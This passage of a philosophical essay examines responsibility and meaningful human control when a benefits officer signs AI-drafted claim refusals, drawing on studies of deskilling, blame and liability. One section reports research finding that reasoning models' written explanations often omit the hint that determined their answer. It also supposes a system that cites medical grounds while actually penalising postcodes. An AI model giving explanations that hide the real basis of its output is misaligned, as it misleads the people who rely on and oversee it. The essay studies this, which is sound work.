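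Ana's system fails the tracking condition for claimants with gaps in their records. Its recommendation should depend on whether the claimant is still ill, but it recommends paying an ill claimant whose clinic kept good records and refusing an equally ill claimant whose records have gaps because she moved house. It is also doubtful that the system meets the tracing condition. Ana knows that the software drafts refusals but not how it picks documents. The engineers know how it picks documents but may never have thought of themselves as responsible for anybody's benefits.

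Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish near (proximal) reasons from distant (distal) ones. A driver's near reason for steering right is that she wants to leave the motorway, and her more distant reason is that she plans to get home safely. They suggest that a self-driving car should respond to a near reason only when this doesn't conflict with a more distant one. So if a driver takes manual control and then fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car should take control back. In Ana's office, the distant reason is to pay people who are too ill to work, and the near reason, which the tool serves very well, is to finish this file before the next one is due.

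Decisions that each look sensible can also form a bad pattern. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full diary, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, whom the head is committed to helping. Over a year, Ana's refusals might likewise fall mostly on people who have moved house or are too ill to travel, and no officer looking at one file would see the pattern.

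### Whose reasons count, and when reasons run out

Veluwenkamp points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is the consideration that moves someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not the person knows it. If Alida carries an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. He argues that meaningful control requires tracking normative reasons, because addicts and people under hypnosis act on motivating reasons but lack control. Ana's case supports him. She believed the claimant had recovered, so a system that followed her beliefs perfectly would still have refused the claim.

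But this makes it hard to tell whose reasons the system tracks. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. The claimant's illness is then as much a reason for the engineer and the manager as it is for Ana. Even if the system had tracked that reason, we couldn't have inferred which of them was in control. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the framework could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, or they could go back to motivating reasons and lose the support of theories of individual responsibility. He prefers the third, which is to use tracking to determine how the system should behave and tracing to identify who is responsible.

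Baum and colleagues reply that roles make the reasons personal. A researcher has a reason to help these students because she is their supervisor, even if the underlying value matters to everyone. Likewise, anyone might have some reason to want sick people paid, but Ana has a special one because deciding claims is her job. The reply works, but it can attach reasons to Ana because of her post, however little control the post gives her. Baum and colleagues have in mind a principal who sets the rules an AI operates under. They assign her a strict form of answerability, which holds regardless of fault because she had the chance to take precautions. In Ana's agency, that description fits the manager who approved the system much better than it fits Ana. This form of answerability also gives us no grounds for blaming either of them.

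Veluwenkamp's preferred solution seems safer for our purposes because it requires us to look for a person who had the understanding and the power to act, though there may be no such person.

Kozlovski raises a different problem, which is that reasons don't always settle what to do. He borrows Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, and they needn't be exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't automatically decide the matter. In such cases several options are reasonable and no calculation will find the best one, so any system that scores them has to use an invented unit of measurement.

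The claimant whose refusal Ana signed was ill and should have been paid, but in some of the other 79 files either decision may be reasonable. Suppose a claimant can work for two hours on a good day and not at all on a bad one, and the rules make payment depend on whether she can "sustain" work. Two careful officers could reasonably disagree. Either recommendation would respond to the relevant reasons, so we can't use tracking to show that one is wrong. If the software settles every such file as a refusal, it has in effect introduced a policy that perhaps nobody at the agency chose.

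Tracing also gets harder. Kozlovski imagines a system that recommends giving an organ to one patient when another had an equally defensible claim. To justify the choice, the doctor needs to know what trade-offs the designers built in. She can't just cite the patient's age, because other factors favoured the other patient. Kozlovski also worries that people faced with several reasonable options will be less inclined to contest the one the system recommends. The software could withhold its recommendation in such cases, but he notes that this could make it much less useful if they are common. It may still be worthwhile for Ana's agency, since these are the files on which an officer's own judgement could make the most difference.

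### Who feels responsible, and whom others blame

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of options affects a person's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people watched ten short videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out up to five, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

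Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and knew less about the situation. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. Participants with one action also made more correct decisions on the first nine flights than the other groups, but cutting six options to two brought no measurable improvement. The paper's abstract reports no change in whether people shifted responsibility to the AI, but its results include a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

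People can feel responsible without being in control, and these ratings measure only the feeling. The last crash was unavoidable, yet participants offered several actions felt more responsible for it than those offered only one. Part of this difference may arise because those with a single action had caused fewer crashes on the earlier flights and so had less to feel responsible for. Even so, people seem to feel about as responsible with two options as with six. Ana's screen has two buttons, so we should expect her to feel responsible even if neither button gives her much control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices" for this reason. Participants could always reject every action, but this couldn't save the drone, and they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

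Other people's blame doesn't closely follow the philosophers' conditions either. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments in which a total of 780 participants read about a hospital whose AI system wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. The participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

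The first experiment, with 260 people, varied whether the nurse had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no part once the system was running. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were nearly the same whether she had to authorise decisions or could intervene. Removing her from the process had a very large effect on ratings of the nurse and a medium to large effect on ratings of the IT staff and the board, presumably because participants moved blame from her to them. Ratings of the AI hardly changed.

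The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. This made no detectable difference to ratings of the nurse. It had a small effect on ratings of the IT staff and the board, accounting for roughly 2 and 3 per cent of the variation respectively. If people think about benefits offices in the same way, they would blame Ana about as much for signing a draft from a badly designed system as for signing one from a well-designed system. That would be unfair to her if the bad design stopped her from recognising the error. People reading a short story about a nurse may not think much about what she could have noticed, but an investigator can consider this.

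### Review capacity and loss of skill

An officer can control only as many decisions as she can properly review. Suppose a careful check takes 20 minutes and Ana has 400 minutes for 80 files. She can check 20, and she has to sign the other 60 unchecked or leave them in the queue. The agency can't solve this by telling her to be more careful.

AI agents that take many steps on their own make the problem worse. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who reviews each step loses the benefit of using the agent, while one who reviews only overall patterns finds some harms too late. They propose adding anticipatory oversight, in which someone specifies in advance what the system is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must stop and ask a person. The overseer then inspects the results and revises the rules.

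Ana's agency could have a rule that any file with an unexplained gap goes to an officer without a recommendation. If one file in ten has such a gap, Ana would get eight a day. At 20 minutes each, they would take 160 minutes, leaving three minutes and 20 seconds for each of the other 72. That might be acceptable if most of those are simple. But whoever writes the rule must first realise that gaps are a problem, and much of the control then passes from Ana to that person.

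Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated machinery into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to keep up, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. Ana's agency has left her with monitoring and intervening and given the planning and teaching to others. She can't learn much because she seldom hears how a refusal turned out.

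Using the tool may also weaken an officer's ability to notice errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to help find adenomas. After that, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

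Each of these 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same months. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of adenomas found per examination didn't change significantly, and neither did the number of advanced ones. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less actively without it.

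Either explanation would matter for Ana. If she used to notice gaps in records and now waits for the draft to mention them, her own process has become less receptive to reasons, and her ability to override the system is worth less. Trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI switched on, so the colonoscopy result doesn't show that the tool is bad overall. But it does suggest that an agency can't assume an officer who was a competent check on the system in her first week will still be one a year later.

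### Signs that control was nominal

Frankfurt proposed that a person isn't responsible for what she did if she did it only because she couldn't have done otherwise. Suppose the software would have reversed any payment Ana approved on this file, but she didn't know that. If she checked the records and signed the refusal because it convinced her, she is like Zappa, and the software's hidden power over her is no excuse for signing. So when we find a restriction on Ana's control, we also have to find out whether it helps explain what she did.

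Lack of time is usually the easiest restriction to establish. If a proper reading takes 20 minutes and the quota allows five, officers can't read most files properly, whatever their instructions say. The quota is a good explanation for why Ana only glanced at a file if she glanced at nearly all of them, but a poor one if she finished by lunchtime and went home.

A lack of real alternatives is harder to see because the screen offers two options. The officer may have thought of telephoning the clinic every day in her first month and given up because the software had no place for it. The missing button could then help explain her decision even if she didn't think of telephoning when she made it. An investigator could ask whether officers telephoned more often before the agency introduced the screen.

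An officer can also appear to have the power to override a recommendation but not have it. Overrides may need approval from a manager who never gives it, or a later stage may restore the original recommendation. If Ana knows this, she has little reason to look for errors, and the agency is partly responsible if she doesn't look.

Penalties for overriding work differently. Suppose each override requires a written justification that takes ten minutes and doesn't count towards the quota. If Ana overrides four drafts in a day, she loses 40 minutes and finishes eight files short. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory she probably keeps guidance control, since she can still recognise a bad draft and would still reject an outrageous one. But the penalty changes how much others can fairly demand of her. Losing 40 minutes is a poor excuse for knowingly letting a sick person go without income, though the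 threat of dismissal would be a better one. The agency, however, chose the penalty, and if overrides fell sharply after the penalty was introduced while the drafts got no better, it has good evidence that the penalty affected its officers' judgement.

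## Judging what the person knew and whether relying on the AI was reasonable

Suppose Ana had plenty of time, faced no penalty for overriding the system, and signed because she believed the claimant had recovered. She controlled the decision, so any excuse must come from what she didn't know.

### What a decider has to be aware of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John seems to need to be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, its likely consequences, and what else he could do instead. If he thought the button was a light switch, he was not aware of what he was doing and probably has an excuse. Philosophers disagree about whether he must be aware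 of alternatives, for reasons like those in the Zappa case.

Ana knew that she was refusing a claim, that a wrong refusal leaves someone without income, and that she could press the other button. But she didn't know that she was refusing someone who was still ill. A person can know what she is doing under one description but not under another. Refusing claims is an ordinary part of Ana's job, so the description that matters is "refusing someone who was still ill".

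Awareness can be enough for blame without amounting to knowledge. Gideon Rosen imagines Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman's belief that it is arsenic is true but rests on bad evidence, so he doesn't strictly know it, yet he is no less to blame. Philosophers disagree more about whether the belief must be in the person's mind at the time. If Ana learned in training that gaps in records often have innocent causes but didn't think of it that afternoon, Michael Zimmerman would count her as ignorant. Critics reply that people could then escape blame by not thinking about what they were doing.

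### Must blame go back to a knowing wrong?

Most philosophers accept that ignorance doesn't fully excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) describes Ed, who walks onto private land without realising it. Ed is to blame for trespassing if he carelessly missed clear signs, but not if he watched for signs and still missed them. He could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office, but ordinary prudence doesn't require that much. Likewise, Ana could have telephoned the clinic about this claim, but we have to ask whether a reasonably careful officer would have.

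Rosen and Zimmerman use this idea to argue that people are blameworthy much less often than we think. Randolph Clarke, in *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, sets out the argument with a clinician who gives a patient the wrong type of blood because she didn't compare the label with the chart:

1. She didn't know the transfusion was wrong, so she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for not knowing.
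2. She is to blame for not knowing only if this resulted from something blameworthy that she did or failed to do earlier, such as skipping the check.
3. She is directly to blame for skipping the check only if she knew that skipping it was wrong. If she didn't, we have to look for a still earlier failure.

The search can end only at something the person did while believing that, all things considered, she shouldn't. People seldom do that, and it is hard for others to tell when they have. If the argument is sound, much of our blame for ignorant wrongdoing is a mistake. It also implies, uncomfortably, that an officer in Ana's office who felt guilty about skipping a training session could be to blame for her later errors, while one who skipped it and never cared enough to feel guilty would have an excuse.

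Clarke thinks someone can be directly to blame without being aware that she is doing wrong. It can be enough that she failed to notice what we could reasonably expect her to notice, given her abilities. In his example, Ann drives through a stop sign and kills a passenger in another car. She is sober, isn't speeding and is watching the road, but she is thinking about a problem she has just solved at work. She did nothing wrong beforehand. Still, she had the ability and every opportunity to notice the sign. A lorry driver who hits a child running into the road is different, because we could not reasonably have expected him to do anything differently.

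Neil Levy objects that people don't notice things at will. Whether Ann's ability to notice works at a given moment depends partly on chance, and he doubts that chance can support a reasonable expectation that she will notice. This is a good reason to be lenient about a single lapse. But if it ruled out blame altogether, we couldn't expect drivers to see stop signs, which seems unacceptable.

Alexander Guerrero takes a position between these two. He argues that someone who suspects her action may seriously wrong another person can be to blame for going ahead, even if she doesn't believe it is wrong. If the Ana who argued for an hour still had doubts when she signed, she knowingly took a risk with someone else's income. If the system had removed all her doubts, Guerrero's principle doesn't apply to her.

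The reasonable standard is easier to use in an office, because an investigator can test what competent officers notice in a file but can hardly find out what Ana was thinking months ago. Rosen could reply that if we can't prove a knowing wrong, we should blame people less, not change the standard. That would be right if ease of use were the only reason for the standard, but the claimant's complaint that an officer should have taken more care makes sense whether or not the officer knew she was being careless.

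The standard must also fit the circumstances. If the agency taught every new officer that gaps can have innocent causes, Ana had a weak excuse for not knowing it. She had a much better excuse if everyone in the office, including her trainers, read gaps as recoveries and nobody told them about successful appeals.

### Responsibility that comes from an earlier choice

Someone who doesn't meet the knowledge condition when she acts may still have derivative responsibility, as with the clinician who skips the check. Loss of control works the same way. Rosen describes Gus, who hits an old lady on the subway after a drug destroys his self-control. He is responsible for the assault if he took the drug deliberately, as a blocked novelist looking for material, but he may not be if someone drugged him against his will.

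Suppose Ana skipped a training session that would have taught her about gaps, because she wanted to clear her queue. This makes her responsible for the later refusal only if she was to blame for skipping it, attending would have made a difference, and her choice is suitably linked to her ignorance. Rosen and Zimmerman's argument requires her to have been aware of the risk. Others require only that she could reasonably have foreseen it. She could have if the session was called "Interpreting incomplete medical records", but not if it was called "Software update". If her manager told her to skip the session, she may not be to blame for missing it.

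Even when all of this holds, it isn't obvious what she is to blame for. Holly Smith (1983) compares three views, on which culpable ignorance excuses the later act fully, partly or not at all. Suppose two officers skip the same session, and only one later gets a file with a gap. If culpable ignorance is a full excuse, both are equally to blame, and only for skipping the session. This is fair to the officers, who differ only in luck, but the claimant has nobody to blame for the refusal itself. If culpable ignorance is no excuse, the officer who got the incomplete file is also to blame for the refusal.

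### Whether she needs an explanation

Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith argued in 2022 that a person who makes a decision based on an AI's recommendation often can't be directly responsible for the result unless she has an explanation of the recommendation. They want a person to make the final decision, partly so that anyone wronged by it has someone to fittingly blame, but they think having a person decide isn't enough.

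In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects April's job application because a hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against black women, but an accreditation body has approved it and Herbert has good reason to think it fair. He knows that he is rejecting April, but without an explanation he isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't directly responsible for that. He isn't derivatively responsible either, because his trust in the system was reasonable.

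They then suppose that Herbert had already put April among his top three candidates, for good but inconclusive reasons, and that the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so they conclude that his choice would be arbitrary whether he kept April or dropped her. If the system's recommendation had matched his own judgment, it would have added nothing. An unexplained recommendation matters most when it differs from his judgment, but then it undermines the responsibility that Herbert was there to bear.

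The explanation they want gives the considerations the system relied on and how it weighed them, so the person can see whether she disagrees with the system about the facts or about what the facts support. Knowing what would have changed the result isn't enough. Suppose Herbert knows that the system would have recommended April if her mother hadn't bribed Yale to admit her. He still can't tell whether the bribe counted against April or merely stopped her degree from counting in her favour.

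The wording of Ana's draft therefore matters. If it reads "no treatment recorded for several months, indicating recovery", she can see that she and the system agree on the fact, and can ask whether it supports the conclusion. If it reads "medical evidence indicates recovery", she has to open the records to see that the conclusion depends on a gap in recorded treatment. But if the draft gave the full reason and Ana didn't read it, she could have known, and this argument doesn't excuse her.

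### Relying on experts, and a case with numbers

Jurors and surgeons responsibly rely on experts whose analysis they couldn't repeat, partly because they know the experts' training and record. If a record like this is good enough, Herbert's choice needn't be arbitrary either.

Suppose that in 1,000 files the system makes 50 errors, and Ana, reading each file carefully without it, makes 120. They make the same error in 20 files. They therefore disagree in 130 files, and the system is right in 100 of these (about 77 per cent) and Ana in 30. If Ana knows only these totals, she should follow the system whenever they disagree, because always overriding it would correct 30 errors and create 100.

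Suppose the draft relies on an unexplained gap in 26 of the 130 disagreements, and Ana is right in 20 of them. If she overrides the system only in those 26 cases, she corrects 20 errors and creates six.

| What Ana does when she and the system disagree | Errors in 1,000 files |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own view | 120 |
| Always follows the system | 50 |
| Overrides only where the draft relies on an unexplained gap | 36 |

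So Baum, Mantel and their co-authors are wrong that a decision without an explanation must be arbitrary, since a record can make it reasonable to defer. But they are right that explanations can help, because Ana can use the third policy only if she knows which drafts rely on gaps. Their point about descriptions also holds, because a good record may justify Herbert in following the system, but he can't learn from it that he is discriminating.

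If Ana knew only the totals, they excuse her for following the system against her own judgement, even though this refusal turned out to be wrong. We shouldn't blame her for a policy we would have advised her to adopt. But the totals are a poor excuse for merely glancing at a draft. An officer who signs every draft makes 50 errors, fewer than Ana makes alone, but the agency could get that result without her. It employs her to bring the total down to 36 by catching errors in the drafts. The agency can hardly complain, though, if it never told her which drafts tend to be wrong.

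The totals also treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose the 30 errors that only the system makes are all refusals of people who are ill, and the 100 that only Ana makes are all payments to people who have recovered. Always overriding would be the better policy if a wrong refusal were more than three and a third times as bad as a wrong payment. Many people would think a wrong refusal is that much worse, given what a sick person loses.

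### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

An explanation helps Ana to know what she is doing only if it is accurate. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning is accurate. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Fluent reasoning can therefore leave out what determined the answer. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may differ for newer ones.

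People also invent respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, so this doesn't justify demanding explanations only from them. An inaccurate explanation can still be useful. If the draft gives a sound argument for refusing, and Ana checks each step against a complete file, the refusal is justified whatever produced it.

The danger is greater across many files. Suppose the system marks down claimants from certain postcodes but always cites medical evidence as its reason. In borderline cases Ana could find each draft reasonable and never be able to know that she was treating people unfairly. More explanations of the same kind wouldn't help. The agency would have to change the postcode on test files and see whether the recommendations changed.

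### Reasons to believe the system

Much of this discussion concerns when we may blame someone after harm has occurred. Babushkina (2025), in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, instead considers a person who has yet to decide and wants to avoid doing harm. She argues that this person has a duty to evaluate the AI's output as a reason for acting, by asking whether it gives them a good reason to believe what it states. In her view, being willing to accept the blame if things go wrong isn't enough.

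Babushkina gives the example of someone who will adopt an animal if it is a dog but can't see it. An AI system with a reported high success rate classifies it as probably a dog. The adopter doesn't know that the system recognises wolves by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. She could easily adopt a wolf that was photographed on grass. Babushkina concludes that if the output isn't a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog, the adopter doesn't yet have enough information to decide. She should look for confirmation or accept that she is risking other people's safety.

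Babushkina goes further and holds that a correct belief based on such a system is correct largely by luck. That seems too strong if the system has a good record on cases like the one in question. Her example better supports the narrower point that a success rate is a reason to believe a result only for similar cases. A system that is right about 95 per cent of claims may be wrong about most claims with gaps. Ana can't investigate this herself for 80 files a day, but she could ask the agency for error rates by type of file. If it refused or didn't know, she would have less reason to trust the drafts.

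Asking the claimant would also help, because she knows why her records stop. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) argues that medical AI can wrong patients by limiting what they can contribute as people who know about their own condition. The system in Ana's office similarly has no place for the claimant's account of the gap, which also keeps Ana from finding out that the system misreads gaps.

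### Deferring on facts and on moral questions

Ana may instead have known that gaps often have innocent causes but thought it fair to hold missing records against claimants, because everyone around her thought so. Her ignorance would then be moral rather than factual. In *Culpability and Ignorance*, Rosen (2003) argues that moral ignorance excuses on the same terms as factual ignorance. His 1999 paper gives the example of a slave-owning lord in ancient Sumer, who would have needed to be a moral genius to see that slavery was wrong.

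Elizabeth Harman disagrees in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). She accepts that someone who puts cyanide in a friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar, may be blameless. But she argues that many people who do wrong are blameworthy even though they responsibly came to believe that their actions were permissible. Attributionists can agree, since such actions can still express a lack of concern for others. Ana would have trouble using even Rosen's defence, since it doesn't take unusual moral insight to see that sick people shouldn't lose their income because a clinic closed.

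An AI's recommendation can also include moral judgements, such as how much doubt should count in a claimant's favour. Landes and colleagues found in experiments that people move towards an AI's moral advice. Is relying on an AI for moral judgements worse than relying on it to read a scan?

Alison Hills argued in 2009 that deferring to someone else's moral judgment can leave a person without moral understanding. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat and comes to believe that eating it is wrong solely because a reliable friend tells her so. Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Someone with moral understanding can explain the reasons in her own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Hills thinks we need this understanding to justify ourselves to others and to do the right thing for the right reasons. If Ana adopts the system's view of how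 to treat doubt without understanding it, she can't properly justify the refusal to the claimant.

Sarah McGrath points out that moral advisers are hard to check. We can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we have to use our own moral judgements to test an adviser's. Similarly, an agency can find out how often the system misreads scans, but it has to decide what would be fair before it can measure how often the system is too harsh.

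David Enoch defends moral deference. He thinks it is wrong to insist on one's own judgement when someone else is more likely to be right and a mistake would harm other people, because this makes them bear the risk. Paulina Sliwa adds that we often ask friends for moral advice, and that this is sensible when we know we are biased. Enoch's argument is persuasive in Ana's case, since the claimant has more interest in getting a fair decision than in Ana's moral understanding. But it requires good evidence that the adviser is more reliable, and McGrath argues that such evidence is hard to get.

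Ana also defers on moral questions when she follows the legislature's rules, and few people would object. The legislature had the authority to decide how much doubt should count in a claimant's favour. The software has no such authority, so Ana needs to know whether a harsh recommendation comes from the rules or from the system. Relying on a well-tested tool to read a scan raises much less concern.

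### How mock jurors judge clinicians

Studies of how the public judges doctors who use AI have mainly asked about legal liability rather than moral blame. In a study published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which a patient was harmed after an AI advised a doctor. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less liable if she accepted the advice than if she rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce how liable they judged her to be.

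In a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI, more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that they tended to judge the radiologist more harshly if an AI had found the abnormality. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, 72.9 per cent held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed when the AI had found it, and 50.0 per cent when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed the AI had found fell to 48.8 per cent.

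This last result fits the knowledge condition well. A correct alarm from a reliable system puts the radiologist in a position to know about the bleed, but she has much less reason to believe an alarm from a system whose alarms are wrong half the time. But participants were probably also influenced by hindsight, since they knew there was a bleed and none of them read about a radiologist who rightly ignored a false alarm. If real juries judge the same way, radiologists will have an incentive to go along with alarms they think are false.

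Ana's case is closest to those in which the person and the AI made the same mistake. In those cases, half of the participants still held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed, so they didn't treat the AI's error as a complete excuse. But the stories varied what the AI found, not how far the radiologist relied on it, so we can't infer from them how people would judge an officer who just signed what the system drafted.

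A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's conduct mattered. Nearly 75 per cent thought she had failed in her duty of care when she reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when she reviewed it twice, although she reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases. According to Penn State, the study didn't examine why. Participants may have taken the second review as evidence of care, which would be reasonable if she really thought again. But an agency could protect its officers in much the same way by making them open every file twice, which wouldn't help claimants if the officers just signed theunchanged decision the second time.

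## Judging whether the person made the conclusion her own

An officer who opens a file twice may still only be passing on the system's judgement. She could have full control over the decision and know everything we could reasonably expect her to know without making up her own mind about the claim. The control and knowledge conditions bear mainly on accountability, whereas attributability depends on whose evaluation the refusal expresses. The refusal expresses Ana's evaluation only if she endorsed the conclusion, meaning that she accepted it as her own judgement and didn't merely let it through. Philosophers disagree about what endorsement requires.

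### Three accounts of what makes an attitude one's own

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt compared two addicts who crave a drug and take it. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him, while the other is glad of it. Frankfurt says the second man identifies with his desire, because he wants it to be the one he acts on, whereas the first is driven by a force that isn't really his. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on.

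Suppose the Ana who glanced signed because she wanted to clear her queue. If she wishes she weren't that kind of officer, she resembles the unwilling addict, although she could resist her desire much more easily. If she is content with it, she resembles the willing addict, and if she has never thought about it, she is a wanton, at least with respect to this file. We can't tell which from the facts of the case. The Ana who checked and the Ana who argued both wanted to decide the claim correctly and were presumably happy to act on that desire, so Frankfurt would count their refusals as their own. But his theory is about motives, so it can show that Ana identified with her wish to get the claim right without showing that "this claimant has recovered" was her own conclusion.

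Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is just one more desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the person herself wants. Frankfurt eventually answered that she needs no further desire if she is satisfied with the one she has, meaning that she has no inclination to change it. That makes endorsement too easy for our purposes. The Ana who glanced is satisfied with the refusal because she hasn't looked at anything that might disturb her.

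Watson's own proposal separates what moves a person from what she values. Her valuational system consists of the principles and ends that she combines with her factual beliefs to judge what is best. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing it. That desire doesn't come from his valuational system, so acting on it wouldn't express what he values.

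On this view the refusal clearly belongs to the Ana who checked. She thinks the agency should pay people who are ill and stop paying people who have recovered, and she refused the claim because she believed this claimant had recovered. The refusal came from her values, although one of her beliefs was false. The Ana who glanced made no judgement about the claim. At most, her values led her to judge that signing was the best use of the next five minutes. For the Ana who argued, the answer depends on what changed during the hour of argument. If the system changed her mind about the claimant's health, the refusal still came from her own values. If it convinced her that the agency should refuse claims whenever there is any doubt, it changed her values, and we need some way to tell whether the new one is hers.

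T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith require less. Scanlon uses the term "judgment-sensitive attitudes", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for attitudes that depend on what a person takes to be a good reason. Fear and trust are examples, but a headache isn't. Smith's best-known case is forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but we still apologise because what we remember reflects what matters to us. Others can therefore ask us to justify such attitudes even if we never consciously adopted them.

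On Smith's account, the Ana who checked and the Ana who argued would both have to answer for believing that the gap meant recovery. The Ana who glanced would have to answer for her inattention, since overlooking the gap may reflect how lightly she took the chance of a mistake. But she can hardly answer for the belief that missing records show recovery, because she never held it, so the account leaves no one answerable for the reasoning in the draft.

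### The attributability gap

In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) argues that AI tools often leave decisions in this state, even when it is easy to find someone to blame. His example is Susan, a recruiter who can hire only one of many applicants. On her own, she would aim for gender balance and diversity but sometimes put team spirit or specialist skills first. She would also look for a good work ethic but be wary of workaholics. These judgements make the choice hers. To save time, she uses a tool that ranks applicants and recommends the promising ones. She knows roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or treats an applicant's commitment to diversity.

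On Zeiser's definition, an attributability gap arises when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the decision and the person hasn't endorsed them. This can happen even if the tool gets every fact about every applicant right, because it may still presuppose different values from Susan's. It also isn't enough for the tool's values to match hers by coincidence, since a choice expresses her judgement only if she had some insight into the values the tool presupposed.

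He considers three remedies. The tool could show its values so that Susan can endorse or reject them, she could adjust it to fit her own, or it could stop recommending and only supply information. The first is hard to achieve. A heat map can show a doctor which part of a scan a model relied on, but not whether relying on that part was reasonable. Some systems recommend breast cancer treatments by predicting what other doctors would have chosen, but knowing that most of her colleagues would have chosen a drug doesn't tell a doctor why it is the right one. Adjusting the tool works only if Susan can tell which settings correspond to which values.

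The third remedy looks the most promising. If a system reports that a mole is potentially cancerous, the doctor and patient still have to choose between removing it, watching it and leaving it alone. However, Zeiser argues that even a purely descriptive tool contains value judgements. Its developers had to decide what to measure, which data to collect and what would count as fair. They also had to decide how strong the evidence must be before the system reports something as true. Philosophers of science have long argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be.

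A calculation shows how this would affect Ana. Suppose her agency removes the recommendation, and the system now reports only "recovered" or "not recovered". Let *p* be the probability that a claimant has recovered, *R* the harm of refusing someone who is still ill, and *P* the harm of paying someone who isn't. Refusing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*R*, and paying has an expected harm of *pP*. Refusing is therefore better only when

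*p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *P*)

If a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong payment, *p* has to be above 0.75. If the two are equally bad, it only has to be above 0.5. Suppose the engineers set the system to report "recovered" above 0.5, and this claimant comes out at 0.6. Ana, who thinks wrong refusals are three times as bad, would have paid her. But Ana sees only the word "recovered", so she refuses, and her decision treats the two errors as equally bad, which she doesn't believe. Showing her the 0.6 would remove this problem, but the number would still depend on judgements about data.

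One objection is that everyone takes facts from other people, whose standards of evidence also involve values. Zeiser accepts this but thinks machine learning is worse, because developers make many of the choices by intuition and may never write them down. That difference seems small to me in principle, since Ana's old medical assessor probably never wrote down how much doubt she tolerated either. But Ana could have asked the assessor, which makes the practical difference larger.

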